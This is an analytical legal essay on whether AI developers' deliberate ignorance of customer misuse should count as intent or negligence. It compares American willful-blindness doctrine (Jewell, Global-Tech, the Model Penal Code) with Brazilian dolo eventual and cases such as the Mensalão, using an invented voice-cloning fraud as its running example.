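# Willful blindness and AI developers: should deliberate ignorance of misuse count as intent or as negligence?

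## Intent, knowledge, negligence and willful blindness in law

Willful blindness means being aware that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. The doctrine exists because many laws punish only people who know a particular fact, such as that goods are stolen or that a parcel holds drugs, and someone who deliberately avoids finding out can truthfully deny knowing. English judges described this problem in the nineteenth century, American courts developed a solution, and Brazilian courts have adopted a version of it under the name *cegueira deliberada*. The same problem arises for companies that develop AI systems, because other people can use those systems to commit crimes.

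In an invented case, a company sells a service that copies a person's voice from a short recording. Within two months, three banks write to complain about callers who use copied voices to pose as customers' relatives. An engineer offers to check the fifty busiest accounts, which would take her an afternoon. Her manager tells her not to, and the company stops keeping the recordings that such a check would need. A fraudster with one of those fifty accounts then copies a woman's voice and persuades her father to transfer his savings.

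This is facilitated misuse, meaning harm that a user or other third party does with the help of an AI system that someone else developed. The company says it did not know, which is true in the narrow sense that it had no actual knowledge, because nobody there was aware of what this customer was doing. A court might still find constructive knowledge, which means treating the company as knowing whatever a reasonable company in its position would have known. Whether either kind of knowledge matters depends on the fault element (also called *mens rea*), which is the state of mind or lack of care that a law requires for liability.

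### Four levels of fault in the United States, two in Brazil

American criminal law has no single national code. Its common vocabulary comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for legislators that the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, published in 1962. The Code's most influential provisions are those on fault, according to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022). Some states enacted them almost word for word. New Hampshire's *General Requirements of Culpability*, for example, use the Code's four terms for fault.

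Under section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code, a person acts purposely when it is their conscious object to cause the forbidden result. If the offence depends on a circumstance, such as a customer being a fraudster, a person acts knowingly when they are aware that the circumstance exists. If it depends on a result, they must be aware that the result is practically certain. A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while a negligent person should have been aware of such a risk but was not. Both recklessness and negligence require a "gross deviation" from the conduct of a law-abiding or reasonable person, so criminal negligence requires more than the ordinary carelessness that supports many civil claims.

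Each level includes the ones below it, so a prosecutor who proves purpose has also proved knowledge, recklessness and negligence. When a statute names no level, recklessness is enough. Willful blindness therefore matters mostly when a statute says "knowingly" and the prosecutor can prove recklessness but not actual knowledge.

Article 18 of Brazil's 1940 Penal Code (Senado Federal, *Código Penal*, 2024) sets out only two categories of crime. A crime is *doloso*, committed with *dolo*, when the person wanted the result or "assumed the risk of producing it". It is *culposo*, committed with *culpa*, when the person caused the result through rashness, neglect or lack of skill. Under the same article, nobody can be punished for culpa unless a statute expressly provides for it. Under Article 20, a mistake about an element of the offence excludes dolo, but the person can still be punished for culpa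 where a statute provides for it.

The words about assuming a risk are the source of *dolo eventual*, the lesser form of dolo. Damásio de Jesus (2010) gives the usual account in *Homicídio doloso no trânsito*, using deaths on the road. In *dolo eventual*, the driver foresees a death as possible and accepts it or consents to it. In conscious negligence (*culpa consciente*), the driver also foresees the death but trusts that it will not happen. The two differ only in the driver's attitude to the danger, and Sousa, in a student thesis on how Brazil's Supreme Court tells them apart, calls the difference narrow.

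The statute gives little help in drawing the line. Lucchesi (2018), in *Acertando por acaso*, points out that anyone who knowingly creates a risk assumes it in some sense, even someone who takes precautions and is merely careless. Brazilian textbooks have mostly followed the jurist Nelson Hungria, who held that the Code adopted a theory of consent, but Lucchesi replies that the article never mentions consent. Eisele (2026), in *Dolo eventual*, also finds the formula ambiguous, but thinks it does describe an attitude of the will. Eisele argues that lawyers should go back to the German sources behind the formula and then update its meaning, because the definition is nearly a century old.

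### Why the two systems do not line up

Lucchesi, who teaches criminal law in Brazil and is admitted to practise in New York, rejects pairing recklessness with dolo eventual and negligence with culpa. The categories partly overlap, but they come from different traditions and involve different tests.

Under the American definition of recklessness, a court asks whether the person noticed the risk, how large it was, and whether anything justified taking it, but not how the person felt about the outcome. Suppose two managers notice the same substantial risk that customers are committing fraud. One doesn't care, while the other foolishly trusts that fraudsters will prefer a cheaper rival. Both may be reckless in the United States. In Brazil, on the usual reading, the first acts with dolo (intent) and the second with culpa (negligence).

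In American criminal law, willful blindness can substitute for knowledge in offences that require knowledge of some circumstance, but it cannot substitute for purpose. A manager who avoids learning about fraud has not made fraud her conscious object, so if a statute requires purpose, the prosecutor must prove it some other way. Prosecutors do not need the doctrine where recklessness is enough, because someone who thinks a fact is highly probable is already aware of a substantial risk.

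Brazilian law treats knowledge as part of dolo (intent), not as a separate level of fault. Lucchesi derives this from article 20, reasoning that dolo must include awareness of each element of the offence because a mistake about an element excludes dolo. Anything short of dolo is either culpa (negligence) or no fault at all. Lucchesi calls this logic binary, with no room for courts to create a third category. A Brazilian judge must therefore classify deliberate ignorance as dolo or culpa, and the Supreme Court justice whose three-part test other judges adopted chose dolo eventual.

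The table sorts the voice-copying manager's possible states of mind under each code.

| What the manager thinks about fraud by current customers | *Model Penal Code* | Brazilian Penal Code |
|---|---|---|
| She wants them to commit it | Purpose | Dolo |
| She is sure that they are committing it | Knowledge | Dolo |
| She thinks it highly probable and avoids checking | Knowledge, unless she actually believes there is none | Dolo eventual if she accepts the risk, culpa if she trusts that all is well |
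| She notices a substantial risk and carries on | Recklessness, if nothing justifies the risk | Dolo eventual if she accepts the risk, culpa if she trusts that all is well |
| She misses a risk that she should have noticed | Negligence | Culpa |

An American court has to separate the third row from the fourth, because a statute that says "knowingly" covers only one of them. In Brazil, the line between dolo and culpa runs through both rows. An American defendant who was only reckless may still be guilty of a lesser offence, if the legislature has created one. A Brazilian defendant who acted with culpa is acquitted unless the statute punishes culpa, and most do not. This puts more pressure on a Brazilian judge to find dolo when the ignorance is blameworthy, even if the judge doubts that it was dolo.

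### From marked bolts to a secret compartment

Writers usually trace the doctrine of willful blindness to the English case of *R v Sleep* (1861). The fullest modern account is an undergraduate thesis by Santos (2026), *A teoria da cegueira deliberada e sua (in)compatibilidade com o ordenamento jurídico*. William Sleep, a metal dealer, had a barrel of 150 copper bolts for ships. Twenty-three bore the broad arrow, the mark of government property, and a statute of 1697 made it an offence to possess goods with this mark. Sleep said that he had not seen the marks. He admitted packing every bolt himself, but many were rusty or hammered, which made the arrow hard to see.

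The jury thought the evidence too weak to show that Sleep knew about the marks, but convicted him because he had reasonable means of knowing. The appeal court quashed the conviction. Having the means to find out is a matter of negligence, and the jury had not found either that Sleep knew or that he had deliberately avoided knowing. The doctrine thus began as a remark, in a case that the defendant won, that a man who wilfully shut his eyes could be guilty.

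A century later the *Model Penal Code* turned the idea into a short rule. Under section 2.02(7), where an offence requires knowledge that a fact exists, it is enough that the person "is aware of a high probability of its existence ..."

The rule does not require an act of avoidance. Under it, the manager knew that a customer was a fraudster if she thought this highly probable and did not believe otherwise, even if she never refused the engineer's offer or deleted a recording. Courts usually describe willful blindness differently. Simons (2022) finds at least two elements in every version of it, roughly a suspicion that the incriminating fact exists and a deliberate failure to resolve that suspicion. The Code in effect requires a stronger version of the first element and drops the second.

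The exception depends on what the person actually believed, so it protects people who are honestly mistaken. A manager who had read the banks' letters and sincerely concluded that they had confused her service with a competitor's would lack knowledge, even if any reasonable manager would have concluded otherwise. Holding an unreasonable belief may still be reckless or negligent. Such a belief is easy to claim and hard to disprove, though a jury can treat an absurd claim as a lie.

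The rule covers the existence of a fact, and the drafters' comment explains that this means existing facts only. The future results of a person's conduct remain subject to the ordinary test of practical certainty. This limit matters a good deal for developers. A current customer's fraud is an existing fact, but strangers' misuse of a model that the company releases next month looks much more like a future result. If it is one, awareness of a high probability of misuse would not be enough to establish knowledge.

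The leading American case is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), which thirteen judges of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard together. In a Tijuana bar, a stranger offered Jewell and a friend marijuana, and when they declined, he offered them $100 to drive a car to Los Angeles. The friend refused because "it didn't sound right", but Jewell accepted. Customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the trunk and the rear seat. According to a drug enforcement agent, Jewell said he had thought there was probably something illegal in the car. He had checked the glove box, under the front seat and the trunk, and because he found nothing, he assumed the border officers wouldn't either. He had noticed an empty space in the trunk but had not looked into it.

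The jury could have decided that Jewell was lying and knew about the drugs all along. The trial judge told the jury it could also convict him if he was not actually aware of them, as long as his ignorance came "solely and entirely" from a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction. Judge Browning wrote for the majority that deliberate ignorance and positive knowledge are equally blameworthy, and that in ordinary speech people "know" many things they are less than certain of. He also argued that if only positive knowledge counted, drug couriers would take care not to have it, and a jury would have to misjudge the testimony or ignore the law to convict a courier who truthfully denied knowing.

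Anthony Kennedy, later a justice of the Supreme Court, dissented with three colleagues. He agreed that a properly instructed jury could have convicted Jewell. His quarrel was with the instruction, and he had three objections:

1. The instruction did not mention high probability. A child whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package on holiday in Mexico may decide to carry it home without learning what is inside, and he is innocent unless he thinks it probably contains drugs. A decision not to look proves nothing by itself.
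2. It did not tell the jury to acquit if Jewell actually believed that the car held no drugs. Jurors might have convicted him because a reasonable man would have searched the car more thoroughly, which is a negligence standard.
3. It allowed a conviction of someone who was "not actually aware" of the drugs. Kennedy thought that true ignorance, however unreasonable, can never satisfy a statute that requires knowledge. He accepted the high-probability rule as a definition of knowledge but not as a substitute for it.

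The first objection also applies directly to software. A messaging or AI company may decide not to read its customers' conversations in order to protect their privacy. The company then has a conscious purpose not to learn what the conversations contain, but that purpose is as innocent as the child's unless the company also has reason to think it would find crime.

In footnotes answering the first two points, the majority agreed that the judge should have stated both elements, but held that the instruction implied them and that the omission did not justify a reversal. It also adopted a warning from the English scholar Glanville Williams, who would find willful blindness "only where it can almost be said that the defendant actually knew". Williams thought the doctrine unstable because judges forget how narrow it is, and he feared that any wider version would amount to the civil rule about negligence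 in failing to find out.

Kennedy has largely won on the wording. The Ninth Circuit's current model instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, requires both awareness of a high probability and deliberate avoidance. It rules out a finding of knowledge if the defendant actually believed the contrary or was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish". This is stricter than the Code, which doesn't require avoidance. The third objection is harder to resolve through wording, and scholars still disagree about the Code's approach. In *The Ostrich Instruction*, Robbins (1990) accepts that deliberate ignorance gives defendants a loophole but calls the high-probability definition an unacceptable way to close it. Rollin Perkins, whose treatise both sides in *Jewell* cited, by contrast thought the rule too narrow, because it misses the buyer of suspicious goods who shuts his eyes and forms no belief either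 way.

### Punishment, damages and penalties

The discussion so far concerns criminal law, but the father who lost his savings may care more about getting his money back. The same conduct can lead to three kinds of proceedings, and the fault element can differ between them.

In a criminal case, the state seeks to punish. A developer accused of facilitating misuse has usually not committed the main offence, so the charge is likely to rest on secondary liability, which is liability for helping or contributing to another person's wrong. The prosecutor must prove the required state of mind beyond reasonable doubt, and the line between knowledge and recklessness, or between dolo and culpa, can decide whether someone goes to prison.

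In a civil case the victim seeks compensation, and proving negligence is often enough. The father could argue that a careful company would have checked the accounts after the banks' letters, without having to prove willful blindness. But some civil wrongs require knowledge, and American courts have applied the criminal doctrine of willful blindness to them. In 2003 a federal appeals court applied it to Aimster, a file-swapping service whose makers had designed it so that they could not see what users exchanged. The court held that this deliberate ignorance was no defence to a claim of contributing to copyright infringement. The Supreme Court endorsed the doctrine for patents in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), and Simons expects that decision to spread its use in both civil and criminal law.

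A legislature can let a regulator fine a company for failing to test a product, keep a record or report an incident, regardless of what the company knew or intended. Similarly, section 2.05 of the *Model Penal Code* generally drops the fault requirement for minor offences that it calls violations, and New Hampshire does the same. Kennedy noted in his dissent that most of the older cases that imputed knowledge to people who had breached a duty to inform themselves involved regulatory statutes. If a law ordered the voice-copying company to investigate complaints of fraud, the manager's refusal to check the fifty accounts would itself break the law, and the regulator would not have to prove what she suspected.

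## How Brazilian courts built their test, and what critics say it punishes

Brazilian courts first used willful blindness in cases of money laundering, which means hiding or disguising the proceeds of a crime. Law 9.613 of 1998 made laundering an offence but created no negligent version of it, so only a person with dolo (intent) can commit it. Germany and Spain punish both intentional and careless laundering. A Brazilian car dealer or banker who carelessly handles dirty money is not guilty of laundering, but critics of willful blindness say judges use the doctrine to convict such people anyway.

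### Eleven cars on a Saturday morning

In 2005 thieves took almost R$165 million from the Brazilian Central Bank's building in Fortaleza. The next morning, a Saturday, a local dealership called Brilhe Car sold eleven vehicles for R$980,000. The buyers left a further R$250,000 as credit for later purchases and paid for everything in fifty-real notes packed in nylon sacks. The bank was closed for the weekend, so nobody discovered the theft until two days after the sale.

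In 2007 a federal judge, Danilo Fontenelle Sampaio, convicted the dealership's owners, two brothers, of money laundering. Lucchesi identifies this as the first Brazilian case to apply willful blindness. For the legal theory, Sampaio copied long passages from Sergio Moro, a federal judge and writer on laundering who later presided over trials in Operation Car Wash, a large corruption investigation. Sampaio found that another man involved in the sale knew the money came from the bank, while the brothers apparently did not but "certainly knew" that its origin was illegal. Because they had neither turned the buyers away nor told the authorities, Sampaio concluded that they had chosen ignorance and accepted the risk.

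This reasoning is inconsistent. If the brothers knew for certain that the money was illegal, Sampaio didn't need a doctrine about people who avoid knowing. If they only suspected it, he had to show how strong their suspicion was and what they did to avoid confirming it. He never compared Moro's criteria with the facts. A sack of banknotes would make most dealers wonder where the money came from, but a dealer who goes ahead with the sale hasn't necessarily avoided finding out.

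The Federal Regional Court of the Fifth Region acquitted both brothers. It held that the large cash payment was suspicious but did not justify presuming that they knew where the money came from. It added that the American doctrine, as Sampaio had applied it, came close to strict liability, which is punishment without fault. The court also held that the charges required actual knowledge, so dolo eventual (accepting the risk) would not have been enough. Moro himself had written that dolo eventual fits only the basic offence in the opening words of article 1, and Sampaio had convicted the brothers under other paragraphs.

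The brothers went free because of the evidence and the wording of the charges, not because the appeal court rejected the doctrine. The court's reporting judge, Rogério Fialho Moreira, wrote that Brazilian courts could adopt it for any offence where dolo eventual is sufficient intent, so other judges could still use it in later cases.

### Suitcases and hotel rooms

The next major case was Criminal Action 470, which Brazilians call the *Mensalão*, or big monthly allowance. In 2012 the Supreme Court (STF) tried 38 defendants over a scheme to buy votes in Congress for the government of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The money passed through businessman Marcos Valério's advertising agencies, which had government contracts. Prosecutors charged some recipients with laundering as well as corruption, and also charged managers of companies that had passed the money along. Some defendants said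 they had not known where the money came from.

Justice Rosa Weber accepted that a person without certain knowledge could still have dolo eventual. Her test applies to someone who has in fact hidden or disguised criminal proceeds, and it has three mental requirements:

1. The person is aware of a high probability that the money comes from crime.
2. The person carries on regardless, indifferent to that probability.
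3. The person deliberately avoids learning more, although able to do so.

All three requirements must be met, and "mere suspicion" does not meet the first. Weber presented them as the ones American courts use in laundering cases, and cited three federal appeals court decisions.

Weber applied the test first to the company managers. She wrote that it was hard to say they had been certain the money was criminal in origin, but that they obviously knew this was highly probable and went on without looking further. She reached the same conclusion about the politicians, who had received large sums in cash, some of it in suitcases and hotel rooms. It was enough that they knew the money came from crime, even if they did not know whether the crime was embezzlement or a fraud at a bank. She inferred dolo, "if not direct, then eventual", from the way the money was delivered.

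The suitcases are good evidence on her first requirement. Someone with lawful money for a politician can send a bank transfer, so a person who collects cash in a hotel room has probably noticed that something is wrong. For the other two, Weber relied mostly on the recipients' failure to ask where the money came from. That silence fits indifference well enough, but it is weaker proof of deliberate avoidance, because a politician who knows he is taking a bribe doesn't ask questions either.

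Weber also wrote that a "minimally reasonable" person would have refused the cash or at least looked into it. This is sound as a remark about evidence, because if almost anyone would have suspected a crime, an experienced politician probably did. But treating it as a rule of law would mean convicting people because a reasonable person would have asked, which is negligence. Judge Kennedy had made the same complaint about the jury instruction in *Jewell*. Weber's test requires real awareness, so it is better to read the sentence as a remark about evidence, but a later judge could easily read it as a rule.

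The case is also an awkward model for ordinary businesses. Lucchesi points out that taking the payments could itself be the crime of corruption, so the politicians had a duty to refuse them wherever the money came from. A car dealer has no such duty when a stranger wants to buy eleven cars, nor does a software company when a stranger opens an account, because their business is lawful unless the customer turns out to be a criminal.

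### What Weber took from Spain

A Brazilian judge who borrows from American law has to explain how the borrowed rule fits a code from a different legal tradition. Weber's answer was that Spain, which shares Brazil's civil-law tradition, had already adopted it. She quoted a laundering case from the Spanish Supreme Court, ruling 33/2005. (Her opinion gives the number as 22/2005, which Lucchesi found to be a civil judgment about injuries from swallowing caustic soda.)

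She took from it the idea that willful blindness can count as dolo eventual. Under the test in the passage she quoted, a person must face the criminal consequences if he can and should know the nature of what another person asks him to do, but prefers not to know and helps anyway. As Lucchesi notes, this test has little in common with the American requirements that Weber had just listed.

| | American rule, as Lucchesi summarises it | Weber's test | Spanish passage |
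|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about the fact | Aware of a high probability, and does not believe the fact is absent | Aware of a high probability | No level stated |
| Attitude | None required | Indifference | None beyond not wanting to know |
| Avoidance | Deliberate steps to avoid confirmation | Deliberately avoids learning more when able to | Stays in a position of not wanting to know |
| Duty to find out | None | Not in the test, though the "reasonable" person remark suggests one | Required |

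The Spanish passage does not mention probability. Taken alone, it could cover a person with only a faint suspicion, as long as that person had a duty to ask.

Spanish courts also have more freedom than Brazilian ones. Spain's code does not define dolo, so judges and scholars can shape the concept, while articles 18 and 20 of the Brazilian code limit judges. Teixeira and Marques (2023), in *A cegueira deliberada como “muleta probatória”*, disagree with Weber about the Spanish court's formulation of January 2005. They think the court treated deliberate ignorance as a separate form of fault that deserves the same punishment as dolo eventual. If they are right, Weber's precedent supports the kind of third category that the Brazilian code excludes. They add that by 2017 the Spanish court had itself objected that the doctrine conflicts with the presumption of innocence.

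The Spanish scholar Ramon Ragués i Vallès studied how Spanish judges had used the doctrine. He found it especially useful to the court in two situations, according to Mello and Hernandes (2017) in *O delito de lavagem de capitais e a teoria da cegueira deliberada*. In the first, the facts contained signs of knowledge that the judges had not bothered to set out. In the second, there were no such signs, and the doctrine allowed a conviction that ordinary methods of proof would have ruled out. The defendant receives a badly explained judgment in the first situation and may be punished for something he did not know in the second.

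### From awareness to indifference

Lucchesi's title, which means "getting it right by chance", sums up his view of Weber's opinion. He thinks that she could have convicted the laundering defendants on ordinary principles of dolo, and that her use of American law did harm.

Lucchesi first objects to the requirement of indifference, which the American rule does not include. He traces it partly to a translation. The majority in *Jewell* wrote that a person can act knowingly by acting "with an awareness of the high probability" of a fact. In a 2007 chapter, Moro translated this as acting *com indiferença*, with indifference, to the high probability. In 2012 Moro was an assisting judge in Weber's chambers, and Lucchesi finds her arguments and references very similar to Moro's, although she did not cite his book.

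Lucchesi's other explanation, which does not depend on a mistake, is that adding indifference made the foreign rule look Brazilian, because Brazilian lawyers usually define dolo eventual by the person's attitude.

In Weber's version, the extra requirement of indifference can help defendants if the judge insists on separate proof of it. Moro's version of the sentence is more dangerous because indifference replaces awareness. People often call a careless driver indifferent to the safety of others, even when the driver never noticed the danger. A judge who looks only for indifference can therefore find it in someone who suspected nothing.

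One Car Wash case shows how hard it can be to separate willful blindness from negligence. Moro convicted a party aide who had let a politician receive money through the aide's bank account. He accepted that the aide might not have known the details of the corruption scheme. But the deposits were large in total, split into small amounts and from unidentified sources, and Moro held that this was enough to alert him. He added that defendants cannot escape liability by choosing ignorance when they could have found out more. The deposits may well have alerted the aide, but "enough to alert him" doesn't establish that they did. It could also describe a man who should have been alerted and wasn't, which would be negligence.

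Weber's test leaves out the American exception for a person who actually believes that the fact does not exist. Article 20 of the Brazilian code, on mistake, could protect that person, but only if the judge considers mistake before treating the ignorance as deliberate. Teixeira and Marques see a more basic conflict, because the doctrine treats ignorance as a ground for finding dolo, while article 20 treats a mistake about the facts as a ground for excluding it.

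### A duty to know

Lucchesi also objects that Weber combined willful blindness with a supposed duty to know. Such a duty brings in constructive knowledge, whereas the American rule depends on what the defendant actually believed.

Some scholars think the doctrine should include a duty to find out. Ragués i Vallès, as Mello and Hernandes report, argues that people should not be held responsible for ignorance of something they had no duty to find out, though he considers a general duty to pay attention to the risks of one's conduct sufficient. This view is closer to the critics' than it looks. If a court requires a duty in addition to awareness and avoidance, the duty protects people who had no reason to involve themselves. The duty does harm when a court treats its breach as proof of awareness, or stops asking about awareness altogether.

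Lucchesi concludes that the willful blindness doctrine has no legitimate use in Brazilian law, which has no category between dolo and culpa (negligence). If a defendant knew enough about the risk, the judge can convict for dolo without the doctrine. On this argument, the doctrine changes the outcome only when the defendant did not know enough, and it then punishes carelessness as dolo, which the code forbids.

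That is a strong argument against using willful blindness as a substitute for dolo, but a weaker one against a judge who uses the term as shorthand for one kind of dolo eventual and requires proof of every element. Lucchesi accepts that knowledge in criminal law can fall short of full certainty, as long as the criteria are precise. He would still object to the label, because a second name for dolo confuses the test, but that objection is much less serious than the charge that the doctrine punishes innocent people.

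His survey of Brazilian decisions suggests that the larger complaint is a real concern. He collected 65 cases from 2007 to 2017, and only seven of the decisions that mentioned the doctrine dated from 2013 or earlier, so most of the growth came after the Mensalão judgment. Yet only one of the appeal decisions cited Weber's opinion, the only one in that judgment to offer any criteria. Many instead cited remarks by another justice, Celso de Mello, which the Supreme Court had summarised in its bulletin. Celso de Mello described the willfully blind person as someone who pretends not to notice something illegal to gain an advantage.

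According to Lucchesi, the remarks appear in neither Celso de Mello's written opinion nor the published transcript. They set no level of probability and give judges no way to distinguish a defendant who pretended not to notice from one who failed to notice. Weber's three elements spread differently, through courts that relied directly or indirectly on Moro's writings. The survey counts uses of a phrase, so it cannot show how many of those defendants a court would have acquitted if it had not used the phrase.

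### Blindness that replaces intent, and blindness that replaces negligence

Gustavo Badaró and Pierpaolo Bottini, two criminal lawyers who wrote a treatise on laundering, warn that judges can turn carelessness into dolo. As Santos reports, they say judges treat generic suspicions as dolo eventual, and a failure to follow anti-laundering procedures as willing participation in the crime. They object that criminal courts then enforce administrative rules. Bottini also reads *Jewell* as requiring more than doubt, so that the prosecutor must prove the defendant saw evident signs of crime and put up barriers against learning more.

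Because Brazil has no offence of negligent laundering, a judge has to distinguish two kinds of blindness. *Blindness that replaces intent* is deliberate ignorance that satisfies a law requiring knowledge or dolo, while *blindness that replaces negligence* is only a failure to find out what one should have known. The second kind may justify a regulator's fine or a claim for damages, if another law provides for them, but not a conviction for laundering.

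Suppose two bank employees must check the source of any large deposit. The first skips the check because it is Friday afternoon. The second reads the customer's file, concludes that the money probably comes from drugs, and asks a colleague to switch off the alerts on the account. Both broke the rule on purpose, but only the second avoided confirming a crime she thought probable.

The first employee's case is easy to misjudge because he deliberately skipped a procedure, but he had no belief about this customer. Teixeira and Marques argue that dolo should relate to the elements of the offence, such as the criminal origin of the money, but that the doctrine shifts it to the breach of a duty. They cite Spanish decisions that treated people who deliberately broke the rules for preventing laundering as if they had deliberately laundered money. They call the doctrine an "evidentiary crutch" because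 it allows a conviction for dolo that the evidence is too weak to support.

The same mistake would be easy to make about the voice-copying company, which stopped keeping recordings after the banks' letters. A competitor might have deleted its recordings from the start to save on storage, without having received any complaints. Both companies chose not to have the information, but the competitor's choice is very little evidence that it thought its customers were criminals.

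Mello and Hernandes collect further objections, two of which are directly relevant to companies. The jurist Luís Greco asks what crime a driver commits if he neglects to look inside the compartments of a car he is transporting. The car might contain drugs, guns or stolen goods, and if the law is really punishing his ignorance, he could be guilty of whichever turns up. Requiring that he thought one particular fact highly probable answers much of this objection, provided the court enforces the requirement.

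Spencer Sydow, who has written a book on the doctrine, doubts that courts can enforce it. No statute or court has put a number on "high probability", and a judge who already knows what happened will tend to assume that the defendant could have foreseen it. Sydow adds that companies often adopt precautionary strategies that leave them without some information. The harm may come years later, and someone else may cause it. He fears that businesses would have to track every consequence of these strategies and everyone they affect.

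### The case for the doctrine

Defenders of the doctrine point out that criminals often hand their money to a specialist launderer who had no part in the original crime. In his 2007 chapter, Moro argued that the laundering law would lose much of its effect if prosecutors had to prove that such a person knew exactly what the crime was. Rodrigo Leite Prado, whom Mello and Hernandes also cite, says that professional launderers rarely learn where the money came from, and that a law that covered only people who knew the source for certain would be largely useless against them. Weber made the same argument in the Mensalão case, saying that a professional launderer is usually indifferent to the source of the money and often declines to find out more.

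They have some support in the history of the statute. The government wrote in its explanatory memorandum to the original bill that dolo eventual would be enough for the basic offence, though not for the related ones. In 2012 Congress removed the list of crimes whose proceeds the law covered, so money from any criminal offence now counts. A launderer who wrongly thinks drug money came from illegal gambling has no defence.

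Supreme Court Justice Marco Aurélio disagreed. He said in the Mensalão case that it frightened him to think dolo eventual could be enough for laundering, and he would have required an actual intention to disguise criminal money. Badaró and Bottini reach a similar conclusion from the wording of the code. When Brazilian legislators want to cover people who lack full knowledge, they write that the person "should know", as they did in the offence of exposing someone to venereal disease, but they did not write this in the laundering law.

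The defenders are right that certainty is too much to ask. A specialist who thinks a client's cash is almost certainly criminal, and takes care not to hear the details, has a guilty mind by most people's standards. But their argument mixes up not knowing which crime produced the money with not knowing whether any crime did. Launderers rarely know which crime it was, and since 2012 a conviction has not required them to. Most professionals probably have a very good idea that the money came from some crime. The argument therefore supports accepting dolo eventual for laundering, a position that many critics of willful blindness can share, but it gives no reason to convict a careless banker who isn't a professional launderer.

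Mello and Hernandes point out that if mere suspicion were enough, anyone working in a sensitive part of the economy would have to investigate every transaction without end. One banknote looks like another, so it is always possible to doubt where money came from.

### Limits from the higher courts

Later rulings have narrowed the doctrine, at least in theory. Santos searched for the Portuguese term in the databases of the two highest courts that hear criminal cases. The search found five Supreme Court rulings, starting with the Mensalão, and thirteen from the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), the final authority on ordinary federal law. Santos studied five of the STJ rulings, two from 2018 and three from February to May 2026. One of the other eight concerned misconduct in public office, which is not a criminal matter, so the term has already spread beyond criminal law.

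In the later ruling most protective of defendants, the Supreme Court acquitted a former state governor of embezzlement. The court held that his senior position did not prove he knew about the diverted money. The prosecution had to show either that he knew or that he had deliberately set up ways of avoiding the facts. Santos thinks the doctrine was unnecessary in three other cases, involving politicians and laundering, because the evidence, which included split deposits and sham contracts, was enough to establish ordinary dolo (intent).

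One of the five STJ rulings distinguishes deliberate ignorance from simply not knowing. The defendant must pretend not to notice something illegal in order to gain or keep an advantage. Santos takes this to mean that the defendant must see that a crime is probable, have the means to check, and actively avoid finding out. The ruling's wording is close to Celso de Mello's remarks, so the test's effect depends largely on whether judges follow Santos's stricter reading.

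The STJ applied the avoidance requirement when it upheld the acquittal of a man whose wife, an accountant, had stolen from the company she worked for. Large sums went into his account, and prosecutors argued that he had been willfully blind. He did not work for the company, had no access to its accounts and had played no part in the fraud. The prosecution needed clear proof that he had consciously kept himself ignorant to escape liability, and his trusting his wife with the family's bank accounts did not prove that.

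In another ruling, the STJ excluded the doctrine from offences that require a specific intent. Officials had awarded a public contract without the legally required competitive tender. Lower courts convicted them by presuming a loss to the public and finding dolo eventual through willful blindness. The STJ held that the offence required both an intent to cause the treasury a loss and an actual loss. Officials who passively or naively overlook gross errors in a tender do not have that intent. American law reaches much the same result by not accepting willful blindness as a substitute for purpose.

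In a laundering case against a firm's managing partner, the STJ ruled for the prosecution, though it also told judges to consider the characteristics of the individual defendant rather than those of an average person, which seems to protect defendants. The lower court had acquitted the partner for lack of proof of direct dolo, even though it found that he probably knew about the money because he ran the firm. The STJ called this contradictory and held that dolo eventual could support a conviction.

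Santos also reports that the STJ asked about the defendant's "potential" awareness of the crime. Asking what a particular defendant could have realised is fairer than asking what an average person could have realised, but it does not establish what the defendant did realise. Mello and Hernandes argue that both forms of dolo in the Brazilian code require actual knowledge of the elements of the offence when the person acts, and that potential knowledge cannot replace it.

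The court also does not always look for avoidance. A driver said he had not known about the cocaine paste and hashish hidden in a rented car, but the STJ upheld his conviction on the basis of willful blindness. It relied on his contradictory story, his nervousness, signs that someone had recently tampered with the fuel tank, and the elaborate planning of the trip. These facts are decent evidence that he knew about the drugs, but they don't show that he took any step to avoid finding out, which the court had required in the case of the accountant's husband.

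## The view that only blindness equal to knowledge should count

Much of the trouble in the Brazilian cases came from judges who skipped part of the test. One answer is to keep the test and make judges apply all of it. On this view, when a law punishes an AI developer for knowingly helping a criminal, a court may convict a developer that kept itself ignorant only if people there were actually aware of a high probability of the crime and deliberately avoided confirming it. Neither vague suspicion nor carelessness, however serious, would be enough. This is close to Justice Weber's test in the Mensalão case, without her remark about reasonable people. The US Supreme Court adopted much the same rule in 2011, in a dispute about deep fryers.

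### A copied fryer

The French company SEB invented a home deep fryer whose outside stayed cool, and patented it in the United States in 1991. Six years later Sunbeam, an American competitor, asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any American patent, but did not tell him it was a copy. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote a letter clearing the fryer. Pentalpha began selling to Sunbeam the same month.

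SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing Sunbeam and other retailers to infringe the patent. Pentalpha replied that it had not known about the patent until April 1998, when Sunbeam told it that SEB had gone to court. A federal appeals court ruled it was enough that Pentalpha had "deliberately disregarded a known risk" that a patent existed, and called this a form of actual knowledge.

In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), which FindLaw publishes in full, eight justices rejected that standard but still ruled against Pentalpha. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a company induces infringement only if it knows that the acts it encourages infringe a patent, and that willful blindness can supply this knowledge. He took two requirements from the federal appeals courts:

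1. The defendant must personally believe that the fact is highly probable.
2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

Alito wrote that these requirements keep willful blindness above recklessness and negligence, using the *Model Penal Code*'s definitions of both. The appeals court's test was too loose because a "known risk" can be much smaller than a high probability, and a company can be indifferent to a risk without trying to avoid learning more.

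The first requirement excludes a manufacturer who never thinks about patents, and one who sees a real chance of a patent but doesn't think it likely. The second excludes a manufacturer who thinks a patent is likely and carries on without trying to avoid finding out.

Alito then applied the requirements to Pentalpha. The company had researched the market and copied the fryer because it thought the technology valuable. Its chief executive, John Sham, held American patents himself and knew that products made for foreign markets usually carry no American patent markings, yet Pentalpha copied a foreign model. The strongest evidence was that Sham did not tell his own lawyer about the copying. Alito could not "fathom" any motive for this except to prepare a claim of plausible deniability. When asked whether the lawyer would have done better with that information, Sham could say only that patent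 searches are not easy.

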